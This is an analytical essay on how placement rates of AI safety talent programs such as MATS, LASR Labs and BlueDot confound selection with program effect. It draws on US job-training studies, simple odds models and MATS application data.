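# Selection effects and cream-skimming in AI safety talent programs

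## What a placement rate says and what it leaves out

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is young and fairly small, and a number of organizations now exist mainly to bring people into it through talent programs such as fellowships, courses, bootcamps and mentorship schemes. Most of these programs justify themselves to applicants and donors by stating how many of their alumni went on to work in the field.

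The programs differ in length and in the support they provide. ML4Good gives participants eight days of free, full-time residential training, according to *ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps*. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs places participants in teams of three or four for 13 weeks, pays each person £15,000 towards living costs and has every team write a research paper, according to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship based mostly in Berkeley and London, pairs each fellow with a working researcher, often from a large AI company. It currently offers 12 weeks at $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. MATS reports in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* that more than 80% of fellows then get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

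*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), by evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, puts total funding for these programs at $70 million or more so far. It also cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026 alone. Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave reasons for funding such programs in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025). He wrote that important institutions compete for a small pool of capable people, and that when they ask him for names he often has too few to give. He also wrote that he had looked at the numbers and was surprised by the return on talent programs.

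Places are scarce, at least in the top programs. MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The lower figure counts everyone who entered the first stage; among people who completed every stage, the share was about 7%. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the program's application data, describes the summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied. A language model graded a first screen and then scored the materials of those who passed. The top 600 or so went on to apply to particular research groups, which ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every eighteen applicants, and put another 63 people on a waitlist. Other programs are easier to enter. ML4Good takes around 20 people from 130 to 150 applications for a typical bootcamp, and an early alignment course run from Cambridge made offers to 342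 of its 450 applicants.

A program's admission criteria matter as much as its acceptance rate. MATS tells prospective applicants that the strongest candidates show commitment to the mission, a record of research or relevant competence, and credible references, and that applicants should already know the main arguments about AI risk. Employers in the field would want much the same things. So when a large share of MATS fellows later get AI safety jobs, the fellowship may have made them employable, it may have selected people who would have been hired anyway, or both.

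### Four quantities

The placement rate is the share of a stated group of participants who work in AI safety at a stated date. The baseline rate is the share of the same participants who would have been working in AI safety at that date without the program. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, because nobody both attends a fellowship and stays away from it. The program effect is the placement rate of everyone admitted minus their baseline rate. Rearranged, that gives

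placement rate = baseline rate + program effect

By definition, a program's placement rate is the percentage of participants who would have reached the field anyway plus the program's effect, so we can't work out the effect from the placement rate alone. Suppose a program places 80% of the people it admits. If 75% would have reached the field anyway, the program's effect is 5 percentage points. If only 20% would have, the effect is 60 points.

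A funder would not be indifferent between them. MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing per fellow, which comes to $43,200 before housing, food or staff. The table below borrows that price for an imaginary program with an 80% placement rate. (The effects are hypothetical and are not estimates for MATS.)

| Baseline rate | Program effect | Cost per additional person in the field |
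|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 points | $864,000 |
| 50% | 30 points | $144,000 |
| 20% | 60 points | $72,000 |

An 80% placement rate is compatible with any effect from minus 20 to plus 80 percentage points, because the baseline, the share of participants who would have been placed without the program, could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The effect could be negative because a fellowship might keep someone from a job they would otherwise have taken, or put them off the field altogether. The effect can't be larger than the placement rate, but that limit is too loose to rank programs by. A course that places 25% of its participants against a baseline of 5% adds 20 points, four times as much as a fellowship that places 80% against a baseline of 75%.

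The program effect is also a net figure. It doesn't count participants who would work in AI safety with or without the program, or those who wouldn't in either case. It is the number of people who enter the field only because of the program, minus the number who would have entered only without it. An effect of 5 people per 100 participants could mean that the program brought in 5 and lost nobody, or brought in 15 and lost 10.

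The definition of a placement rate should include a date, because without one it is unclear which program effect to ask about. For example, a fellow might start an AI safety job this year when she would otherwise have started one two years from now. She would count towards the program effect at a one-year follow-up but not at a three-year follow-up, even though nothing about her career had changed in between.

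The selection effect comes in when somebody compares participants with other people. It is the part of a difference in outcomes that comes from who was admitted and not from what the program did. Suppose that two years after an application round 80% of the admitted applicants work in AI safety and 30% of the rejected ones do. The gap is 50 points, and it splits at the baseline rate of the admitted group:

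50 = (80 − baseline rate) + (baseline rate − 30)

The first bracket is the program effect and the second is the selection effect. With a baseline of 75%, the program accounts for 5 points of the gap and selection for 45. With a baseline of 40%, the program accounts for 40 and selection for 10. So a comparison with rejected applicants doesn't isolate the program effect unless the two groups had similar prospects to begin with. It is still better than the usual practice of reporting the 80% alone, which readers compare with zero without realizing it.

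### What the programs publish

That situation is nearly universal. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programs, including MATS, LASR Labs, the course provider BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, the Talos Fellowship and the AI company Anthropic's fellows program. She used AI tools to search for each program's published claims about its own results and checked every figure herself against the live page. She is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs.

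None of the 17 programs had published a comparison group, whether through follow-up of rejected applicants, matched controls or randomization. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them had asked their own participants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, out of somewhat fewer than 17, since not every program runs a survey. One gave a full cost per outcome, including staff and overheads. Two printed caveats alongside their headline figure. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran, which leaves a program free to choose afterward whichever definition of success makes its results look best.

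An audit like this can miss a report published somewhere obscure, so it is better at catching wrong figures than at finding every report. The central count still looks safe, because Ryan Kidd of MATS, in a long reply to Thomas-Walters, pointed to alumni surveys and unpublished work but not to a published comparison group. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never released them. The audit counts only what outsiders can check, and some funders may have further evidence that outsiders have to take on trust.

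She also noticed that programs with less funding seemed to assess themselves more rigorously. AI Safety Camp, which operates on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program to have commissioned an external assessment and published it in full, while BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, offered one sentence. According to Kidd, AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising had mostly failed, and better-funded organizations had little incentive to do the same. If he is right, the pattern reflects what donors asked for more than how seriously anyone took the question, and donors may not have been asking for enough.

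### Reading the headline figures

The most impressive figures in the audit came from the documents that gave the least detail. LASR Labs states that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". The claim appears in recruitment posts, including *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* and the post for winter 2027. These list some well-known employers but give no number of alumni, date or method. The wording would also count someone who took an AI safety job and left it after three months. LASR's cohorts have 12 to 16 people, so a single person moves a cohort's rate by 6 to 8 percentage points.

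The Talos Fellowship claimed 70% in a donation appeal and gave the count, 58 of 83 alumni, which most programs don't do. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". That claim includes a time limit, unlike the other two, but BlueDot did not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. "Graduates" presumably excludes people who dropped the course.

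MATS has published more than most programs, and its figures show how much a placement rate can change with the group, date or definition. For its 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 46% of alumni answered a survey, and 78% of those respondents were doing alignment work. That 78% combines the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. If placement means a position in an organization, the same answers give a rate of 49%. In the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers fellows who stayed for the extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of MATS and another 22% were doing some related work. The advertisement for autumn 2026 gave a figure of 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025, and the MATS website now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026.

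These figures don't contradict each other, and the fall from 80% to 75% does not show that the program got worse, because the newer group includes people who graduated in 2025 and have had less time to find a job. The MATS extension typically begins about two weeks after the main phase ends and runs for up to a year, according to MATS's *Winter 2026* program page. A count of alumni six months after the main phase will therefore include many who are doing AI safety research on a MATS stipend. Whether they count as placed depends on the definition, and if a program doesn't state its definition, readers can't tell whether its placement rate includes them.

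Some programs avoid the problem by reporting an outcome other than placement. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and reports that over 65% of them published work from the fellowship. That figure doesn't show where fellows went afterwards.

After the audit, ML4Good, which was not among the 17, told Thomas-Walters that her post had nudged it into publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to alumni who did not answer, a full cost per outcome, caveats, and outcome measures it chose before sending the survey. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort. Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

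### An invented cohort

A hypothetical example shows where the errors enter. A fellowship admits 100 people, and 92 of them finish. It later surveys its alumni, and 46 of the 92 respond. Of those 46, 39 (84.8%) work in AI safety, so the fellowship announces on its application page that 85% of its alumni work in AI safety.

The case is realistic, and nobody in it has lied. Half of the finishers answered, slightly above MATS's 46% response rate in 2024. But readers of the page can't tell that the 85% is based on 39 of the 100 people who started.

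The figure means little without knowing what the fellowship counted as work in AI safety, and as of what date. It may have counted doctoral students, people living on savings and writing alone, or fellows still on its own payroll. Readers would also need to know what happened to the 8 people who left early, who are missing from the denominator because it includes only "alumni". The 46 finishers who did not reply may be doing as well as the 46 who did, or they may not have replied because they had nothing to report.

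Even a perfect count of all 100 would give only a placement rate. We would still need the baseline rate, which is how many of the 100 would have been working in AI safety anyway. A job for an alumnus also doesn't always add a person to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good, and none of the programs she audited had published anything on that.

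If the fellowship chose the 100 applicants with the best prospects, it may have engaged in cream-skimming, which means admitting the people with the best expected outcomes when rejected applicants would have gained more from the place. In that case, the selection that produced the 85% placement rate also lowered the program effect, and the fellowship would see only the placement rate in its own data.

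## Why picking the strongest applicants can pick those who need the program least

Economists studied cream-skimming in government job training long before AI safety fellowships existed. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, the US government funded more than 600 local centers that trained people on low incomes or welfare and helped them find work. It set targets for the centers, mainly for the share of trainees who had a job, either when they left the program or 13 weeks later, and for the wages of those who had found one. A center that met its targets could receive a bonus worth as much as 20 to 30% of its regular budget.

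The government was therefore rewarding placement rates, and *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) gives practical reasons why. Officials can count jobs quickly and cheaply. Estimating what trainees would have earned without the program takes years, costs much more and leads to disputes about method. A fellowship with a handful of staff is in much the same position.

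Congress had told the centers to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training. Critics feared that centers would instead admit people who were about to find work anyway, since they counted equally towards the targets. Writers called this cream-skimming, but they used the term loosely. Some meant admitting people who would do well without the program, and others meant admitting people who would do well after it. The two groups could differ, since some people might do well only because of the training.

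Even a center that cared only about helping its trainees had a reason to skim. It could spend the bonus only on later cohorts, so it might accept easy cases this year to help more people next year. But if the bonus is large and hard to win, many centers will give up useful work without winning it. A fellowship whose next grant depends on this year's placement rate faces a similar choice.

### What the job-training experiment found

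JTPA is a useful precedent because researchers ran a large experiment on it. At 16 centers, they randomly assigned applicants whom staff had already accepted either to the program or to a control group that could not use it for 18 months. They surveyed both groups after about 18 months, and part of the sample again after about 30. The control group provided a direct measure of how similar people did without the training, and AI safety programs have no such measure.

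An experiment like this gives the average gain for a group but not the gain for any one person. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by traits recorded before training, such as schooling, age, recent work and whether they received welfare. For each group they calculated the average gain and the average score on the short-run measures that earned centers their bonuses. If those measures had steered centers towards the people who benefited most, the groups with high scores would also have had large gains.

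Short-run outcomes mostly did not predict how much groups gained from the program. The analysis compared four short-run measures with four measures of gain, separately for women and men, which makes 32 comparisons. In 20 of them, groups with better short-run outcomes tended to gain less. In the comparison with the closest fit, groups of women with higher wages on leaving the program had gained less employment by the 18-month mark, but this relationship explained only about 12% of the variation in gains between groups. It was also the only one of the 32 that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two such results.

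So the placement and wage figures were a poor guide to who had benefited. The experiment is weaker evidence that outcomes and gains were truly unrelated, because each group's estimated gain contains a lot of random variation that no measure could have predicted. When Heckman, Heinrich and Smith returned to the data in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), they acknowledged that it made no strong case either way about the harm from cream-skimming.

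They had also compared people at the same earnings rank in each group, such as the median trainee with the median member of the control group. This shows who gained only if training leaves everyone's rank unchanged, which is a strong assumption. On that assumption, women in the bottom fifth gained nothing, because they earned nothing in either group. Women between the 20th and 90th percentiles gained a fairly steady amount, around $800 over 18 months, and those in the top tenth gained more. Men's gains were roughly flat from the 10th percentile to the middle, then dipped and rose again.

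On these figures, a center that skimmed would have done about as much good as one that chose evenly from everyone above the bottom fifth, and much more than one that concentrated on the bottom fifth. The 2002 paper concluded that cream-skimming had modest effects on efficiency at most, and that objections to it had to rest on fairness. Citing JTPA as proof that skimming wastes places therefore overstates the evidence.

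There is a further catch, because the researchers could only study people whom the centers had accepted. At the one center with suitable records, in Corpus Christi, Texas, about a third of applicants got that far. Heckman and colleagues use an invented example to show why this matters. It has four equally common types of applicant, and the center has room for half of them:

| Applicant | Gain from training | Short-run score |
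|---|---|---|
| Gets on with the instructor, takes the first job found | 100 | 50 |
| Gets on with the instructor, holds out for a better job | 120 | 20 |
| Doesn't get on with the instructor, takes the first job found | 50 | 50 |
| Doesn't get on with the instructor, holds out for a better job | 80 | 10 |

The average gain is 110 if the center picks the people with the largest gains, but only 75 if it picks those with the highest scores. Everyone it admits by score scored 50, so it couldn't find a relationship between scores and gains in its own records, or tell from them that it had chosen badly. The same could happen to a fellowship that studied only its own alumni.

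### How much skimming there was

Estimates of how much JTPA centers skimmed depend on the comparison used. Heckman and colleagues report an analysis of 1987 Tennessee data by Kathryn Anderson and colleagues, in which the placement rate was 70.7%. Anderson's model predicted that the rate would have been 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random, which implies that selection added about 9 points. The centers did not cause all of that difference, because many eligible people had steady low-wage jobs and never applied.

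In a 1995 study, Heckman and Smith tried to separate the stages. People with fewer than ten years of schooling were underrepresented partly because many had never heard of JTPA. Among applicants the centers had accepted, those without a high school education or recent work were less likely to end up enrolled, as were Black applicants and those from poorer families. Staff had the most influence at that stage, although some applicants may have dropped out by choice.

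*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) used data on everyone who applied to the Corpus Christi center over two years and found the reverse of skimming. Caseworkers preferred the applicants who were least likely to find work, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest. The paper found only weak evidence that they picked the people who would gain most. But this was one center out of more than 600, and Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) report that agencies made enrollment decisions consistent with maximizing their measured performance. The incentive to skim was evidently real, but staff who disagreed with it could favor needier applicants instead.

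### Testing the argument on AI safety programs

In AI safety, the argument is that programs admit people who show signs of later success, but those signs also predict success for people who never attend a program. Because a person either ends up working in the field or doesn't, a program can do little to raise the chances of someone who was already likely to. So the program with the highest placement rate doesn't necessarily have the largest effect.

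The most selective programs probably look for signs of later success. Kidd writes that MATS deliberately selects the strongest people in its applicant pool. He adds that the mentors, who volunteer their time, make the final choice, and that the top mentors want to work only with the best. Nobody in that process seems to prefer weaker candidates, as the Corpus Christi caseworkers did. Whether MATS can recognize the strongest people is a separate question, and its application data provides some evidence on it.

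The same signs can also predict success without the program, though some do so more than others. In job training they largely did, and Heckman and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which most of the variation in trainees' outcomes would have existed without the training. In AI safety, the clearest example is prior commitment, meaning an applicant's intention to work in the field and any steps already taken towards it. Someone who has left a job to study alignment will probably keep looking for a way into the field after a rejection.

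Skill is a less clear sign that an applicant doesn't need the program. A gifted machine learning engineer who knows nobody in AI safety might do very well after a fellowship but have little chance of entering the field without one. A program that admits on skill alone may therefore skim less than one that, like MATS, also asks for commitment.

A program can add at most 20 percentage points to the chances of an applicant who is already 80% likely to enter AI safety. JTPA's evidence on gains is little help here because most of it concerns earnings, which have no upper limit. Someone who would have earned well anyway can still earn another $800, but a program can't raise the chances of someone who would certainly have entered AI safety. Thomas-Walters made a similar argument when a commenter on her audit suggested that a few exceptional fellows might account for much of a program's value. She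 replied that such people achieve a lot but are also the most likely to have done so without a fellowship.

The ceiling matters only if strong applicants start near it, and nobody has measured how likely they are to enter the field without a program. If the typical MATS fellow had a 40% chance of entering the field without MATS, the program could raise that chance by up to 60 percentage points, and the objection would be much weaker.

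### A model of who gains most

A simple model of a program's effect uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A person with an 80% chance of entering the field has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a program multiplies everyone's odds by 2.72, which is an increase of one unit in log-odds, the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. The person with an 80% chance then has odds of about 10.9 to 1, or a 92% chance.

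| Chance without the program | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |

If the program admits 100 people from the top row, 92 enter the field, 12 of them because of the program. If it admits 100 from the middle row, 62 enter, 24 of them because of the program. Choosing the middle row therefore lowers the placement rate by 30 percentage points but doubles the number of people who enter the field because of the program.

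It helps to count the people who are turned away as well. Suppose that 100 applicants with an 80% chance and 100 with a 38% chance compete for 100 places. If the program takes the stronger group, 92 of them enter the field along with 38 of the people it rejected, which makes 130. If it takes the other group, 62 of them enter and so do 80 of the rejected, which makes 142. The field ends up with 12 more people, and the program has a much worse figure for its website. (This assumes that there are enough jobs for everyone.)

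In general, if *p* is the chance without the program and *k* is the number that multiplies the odds, then

gain = (*k* − 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *p*)

The gain is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1, because the product *p* × (1 − *p*) is small there. The gain is largest when *p* equals 1 / (1 + √*k*), which is 38% for a program of this strength. Anyone with a starting chance between about 8% and 80% gains more than the 80% applicant. With a stronger program, the gain peaks at a lower starting chance. If the program multiplied the odds by 10, applicants with a 24% chance would gain the most, and even a 5% applicant would gain more than an 80% one.

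All of this depends on the assumption that the program multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Other assumptions are just as easy to write down. The ones below all raise an 80% chance to 92%, but they disagree about everybody else:

| What the program does to each person's chance | Gain from 80% | Gain from 38% | Gain from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the chance itself by 1.15 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
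| Adds 12 points | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Multiplies the odds by 2.72 | 12 | 24 | 7.5 |
| Removes 60% of the chance of not entering | 12 | 37 | 57 |

In the top row the program should take the strongest applicants, in the bottom row it should take the weakest, and if it adds 12 points to everyone the choice makes no difference. A program that admitted only people with an 80% chance of placement without it would record a 92% placement rate in all four cases. It couldn't tell from its own cohorts which row applied to it, even if it knew their baseline rate.

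The program might also help strong applicants more than weaker ones. Perhaps only strong applicants can turn three months with a good mentor into a published paper, while others spend the time learning the methods. Suppose the strongest applicants have a 60% chance on their own and the program multiplies their odds by 6. Their chance rises to 90%, a gain of 30 points, which is more than the 24 points for the 38% group. In that case the program has the largest effect on the cohort with the highest placement rate, and is right to pick it.

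If the strongest applicants start with an 80% chance, extra help for them can't reverse the result, because they can gain at most 20 points. The program would also have to help the middle group less. The two groups break even when it multiplies the middle group's odds by about 1.6 instead of 2.72. So a defender of picking the strongest has to show either that they start well below 80%, or that everyone else benefits much less from the training.

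*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested the constant-odds assumption on a very different problem, getting students to renew their financial aid applications. In an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York, a random selection received texts and emails reminding them to renew. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

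In the 2017 data, reminding only the half of students chosen by the constant-odds model captured about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half. Reminding the half who were least likely to file captured less than a third, probably because students who were far from filing were also hard to persuade. The best policy was to start with students whose chance of filing was in the middle and remind the least likely last.

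This supports the general shape of the model, but a fellowship that responded to criticism of cream-skimming by admitting the applicants least likely to succeed could easily do worse than a lottery. Picking the students most likely to file clearly beat picking at random. But the average student had only a 37% chance of filing, so many in the likelier half were probably still far from certain to file. A fellowship that takes 4% of its applicants may be choosing people who are much more likely to succeed anyway.

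A text message is also very different from three months of research training. The reminders multiplied the average odds of filing by only about 1.3 in 2017 and 1.6 in 2018, and a reminder mostly helps people who were about to act. Athey and colleagues caution that their model may perform poorly where gains vary for reasons other than the starting chance. That could well be true of a fellowship, where much depends on the mentor.

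### Applicants who select themselves

A program can have a high baseline rate without any skimming, because its applicants were interested before anyone screened them. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the AI Safety Fundamentals course at BlueDot Impact, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because its topic already interests them, so the organizer will "never know the counterfactual of which steps they took because of your course". He is right that an organizer can't learn this by watching what alumni do next, but "never" is too strong, since the JTPA researchers found out by assigning places at random.

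Bernardi's account of the course's early days gives reasons to expect both high and low baselines. Before the course existed, newcomers taught themselves from blog posts or asked researchers for help. Bernardi thought it plausible that people willing to work through that material alone would make successful researchers. Such people might have entered the field without a course, though more slowly. He also remembers many people who were interested but had no way to pursue it. Newcomers came to his reading group in Cambridge, couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back. When the course first opened online, 230 people from around the world applied, and some of them might not have got beyond being interested without it.

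Self-selection and selection by the program need different remedies. Suppose that 30% of a fellowship's applicants would enter the field without it, but 60% of those it admits would. If the fellowship instead chose applicants at random, the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway would fall from 60% to 30%. To lower it further, the fellowship would have to change who applies by advertising in other places. In job training, too, staff could influence who applied through their marketing and their choice of partner organizations, so the two kinds of selection aren't entirely separate.

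How much of the selection happens during admissions varies between programs. The early Cambridge course turned away only about a quarter of its applicants, so most of the selection must have happened before anyone read an application. The admissions process at MATS has far more scope to raise the baseline.

Rejected applicants also chose to apply, so comparing participants with them removes much of the self-selection but leaves the selection by admissions staff. If evaluators instead compare participants with a group such as all recent computer science graduates, the gap reflects both kinds of selection, and the program will look far more effective than it is.

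### Would the strongest applicants have gone elsewhere?

Kidd responds to the suggestion that MATS picks people who would have made it anyway. He argues that the best applicants would presumably take a better option if they had one, such as a job they could start immediately. He describes the pay as fairly modest and thinks a full-time job at an established AI safety organization carries more prestige than the fellowship. On this view, when strong applicants accept a place, it is a sign that they need it.

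This has some merit because applicants who already hold a good offer can turn MATS down, so those who start the fellowship should have a lower baseline rate than everyone who was offered a place. The argument also counts against the most extreme version of the cream-skimming charge, that fellows could have gotten the same jobs immediately.

But accepting a place shows only that a fellow preferred the fellowship to whatever else she had at the time or expected to have soon. She may even have had a job offer, since an employer may agree to delay a permanent job until after a 12-week fellowship, and some people would choose a particular mentor over a junior post. A doctoral student may be able to spend a summer at MATS and give up very little.

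The larger problem is that a baseline rate covers a period of time, often a year or more. Suppose nobody in a cohort has an AI safety job available on the day they accept. If each of them had a 2% chance per month of finding one without the program, about 30% would have one within 18 months. At 8% per month, about 78% would. If the program's placement rate at 18 months were 80%, its effect would be 50 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second. Kidd's observation is equally true of both cases. He also says that MATS's main goal is to get people into the field faster, which is a different benefit from adding people who would never have joined it.

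Everyone in the job-training experiment's control group had applied for training, been accepted and then been randomly denied a place. About four-fifths of the women in that group still earned something over the following 18 months. Some of them already had jobs when they applied, and a few weeks of paid work is a much lower bar than a research position. For a fellowship, the equivalent figure would be the share of equally strong applicants without a place who were working in AI safety 18 months later.

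## Checking whether admission favors the committed and the credentialed

No AI safety program is known to have measured that share. A program can still test an earlier step in the argument, which is whether it admits people who already looked likely to enter the field when they applied. It can do this by comparing the application forms of the people it admitted with those of everyone else who applied. If the admitted group had more experience in AI safety, say, or better research records, then admissions favored those traits, whether or not anyone intended it.

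Checking admissions records tests only half of the cream-skimming argument, because the records can't show whether commitment and credentials lead people into the field without the program. But if a program's admissions favor neither trait, selection for those traits can't have raised the baseline rate much.

The most detailed public figures are about MATS. *MATS fellow selection* is the overview page for 31 analyses of application data from five cohorts. Many of the analyses are about the summer 2026 round.

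### Who wrote the MATS analysis

The overview is dated May 10, 2026, but it is unsigned and the site has no organization's branding. MATS staff probably wrote it, because the analyses use application files, references and mentors' private ratings of fellows, which outsiders would not have. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* also credits someone called Sanyu with re-sorting the applications from two earlier cohorts, and the MATS website lists a person of that name as running the application process. It is unclear whether MATS approved the site as an official publication.

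The methods notes also mention a CLAUDE.md file and a "project memory", which suggests that an AI coding assistant did much of the work. That might explain why the written summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them. According to one summary, mentors ranked roughly 60 to 70% of the applicants whose application scores were in the top tenth. The table gives 28.7% for the top fifth. Even if all the ranked applicants in that fifth were in the top tenth, the share there would be only 57%. Another summary lists government referees as a disadvantage, but its table shows a small advantage.

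The tables are safer to rely on, but their counts of people who reached the third stage are inconsistent. One table gives 804 and another gives 1,059, while the general description gives about 600.

### From application to offer

In the summer 2026 round, a language model screened and scored applications in the first two stages. In the third stage, people applied to streams, MATS's name for its research groups, and the mentors in each stream ranked the applicants they wanted, often after interviews or work tests. The counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, except for the last row, which comes from its *Stream–applicant matching*.

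| Point reached | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted an offer | 108 | 4.9% |

In most of the analyses, the outcome being predicted is whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that a ranking differs from an offer because cohort size limits only offers. The 63 ranked applicants who did not receive offers went on the waitlist. Rankings are therefore a good way to study mentors' preferences, but a placement rate for this cohort would describe the people who enrolled. If offers went to the applicants whom mentors ranked highest, fellows will differ from the rest of the pool by more than the figures for ranked applicants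 suggest.

The analyses use AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a trait separates ranked applicants from unranked ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher on the trait than a randomly chosen unranked one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means the trait separates the two groups perfectly.

AUC has two advantages over comparing averages. It doesn't depend on units, so a count of courses can be compared with a score out of 100. It also doesn't depend directly on the number of places, so a program that admits 5% of its applicants can be compared with one that admits 50%.

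### Signs of commitment

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested three measures from the application form. The first was a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ordering of AI risks matched a reference ordering. The other two were how long the applicant had been engaged with AI safety and which kinds of activity they had done, such as courses and research programs. Two further analyses covered referees and people who had applied to MATS before.

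| Sign of commitment | Share ranked by a stream | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference ordering | 3.8% in the bottom fifth, 15.1% in the top fifth | 0.646 |
| Years engaged with AI safety | not given | 0.597 |
| Number of kinds of past engagement | not given | 0.525 |
| Referee from an AI safety organization | 19.6% with, 7.2% without | about 0.58 |
| Applied to MATS before | 15.2% of returning applicants, 6.2% of first-timers | about 0.61 |

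(The last two AUCs don't appear in the analyses, but they follow from the published counts.)

Admissions favored the committed on every measure except perhaps the count of past engagement, which does barely better than chance. None of the other measures is strong either. The AUC for agreement is 0.646, so if you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the unranked one would have the closer agreement about a third of the time.

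The share of applicants ranked rose steadily with agreement, from 5.3% to 8.4% to 10.5% across the middle three fifths. MATS's summary attributes most of this to the first two stages, before mentors saw any applicants. But among people who had reached the third stage in the empirical track, the largest track, the AUC was still 0.612. Mentors apparently also preferred agreement, or something correlated with it.

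Agreement may not measure commitment at all. Someone who has read one introductory syllabus could reproduce the reference ordering without intending to change careers, while someone who left a job to work on a risk near the bottom of that ordering would get a low score. The question tests whether an applicant knows and shares the views of whoever wrote the ordering. Agreement may still predict who enters the field, since those views are common among people who work in it, but it would do so as a sign of familiarity rather than determination.

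Years of engagement has the opposite weakness. It reflects something an applicant did, but it measures time rather than effort, so someone who has read a newsletter since 2022 outscores someone who began full-time research last year. MATS could use only 1,235 of the 2,203 applications for this measure, partly because the answers were free text and the analysis dropped the very long ones. People with complicated histories in the field may be the most likely to write long answers. MATS describes the measure in its summary as weak and close to chance, but the measure's AUC of 0.597 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.549 to 0.646, which excludes 0.5 and overlaps the interval for agreement.

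The count of past engagement gives a serious research program the same weight as a weekend course. The form should have shown which programs people had attended, but a fault swapped two of its panels, so those details are unreliable for most applicants.

A low AUC can also hide heavy selection if nearly everybody who applies is already engaged. Suppose 90% of a program's applicants have taken an AI safety course and the program refuses everyone who hasn't. Every fellow will have taken a course, yet the AUC for course-taking would be only about 0.55, because most of the rejected applicants had taken one too. The analysis can detect how much admissions selected for engagement, but not how engaged the applicants already were.

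The application process itself probably does some of this selecting. yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending about 22 hours applying to MATS: 4 on the general application, 13 on applications to particular streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS also required two references. According to MATS, the stream run by interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has a work test of about 12 hours. People with a mild interest in AI safety and a demanding job are unlikely to finish, and those who never start leave no record to analyze.

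### Referees, returning applicants and people mentors already know

The gap for referees is the largest in the table, but the comparison exaggerates it. The group without an AI safety referee includes 412 people with no recorded referee, and mentors ranked only 0.7% of them. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, many applicants who left the process early never submitted references. Excluding those 412 people, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with an AI safety referee and 8.9% of those without one, so the rate is still more than double.

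A referee from an AI safety organization is a better sign of a high baseline than agreement or years of interest. It means that someone in the field has worked with the applicant, or was at least impressed by them, and will vouch for them. That person could presumably also recommend the applicant for a job. The measure therefore reflects both commitment and access, and access is one of the main things a fellowship is supposed to provide.

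Returning applicants did better at every point. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* plays down the difference among applicants who reached the third stage, but its table shows that mentors in the empirical track ranked 25.9% of returning applicants at that stage and 14.6% of first-timers. The ratio between the two groups' rates fell from 2.4 in the full pool to 1.8 at the third stage, but the gap in percentage points was slightly wider.

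Returning has less clear implications for the baseline. Applying again after a rejection is good evidence of commitment, and committed people keep looking for other ways into the field. They may also have improved since the first attempt, or learned to write a better application. But most of them presumably went without the kind of AI safety job they wanted between applications, or they would not be applying for a 12-week fellowship. MATS didn't ask which earlier cohort people had applied to or how far they got, so nobody can separate persistence from lack of success in a "yes" on the form. Years of engagement is ambiguous in the same way, because a person who has been interested for five years and still needs a fellowship has also spent those years without getting into the field.

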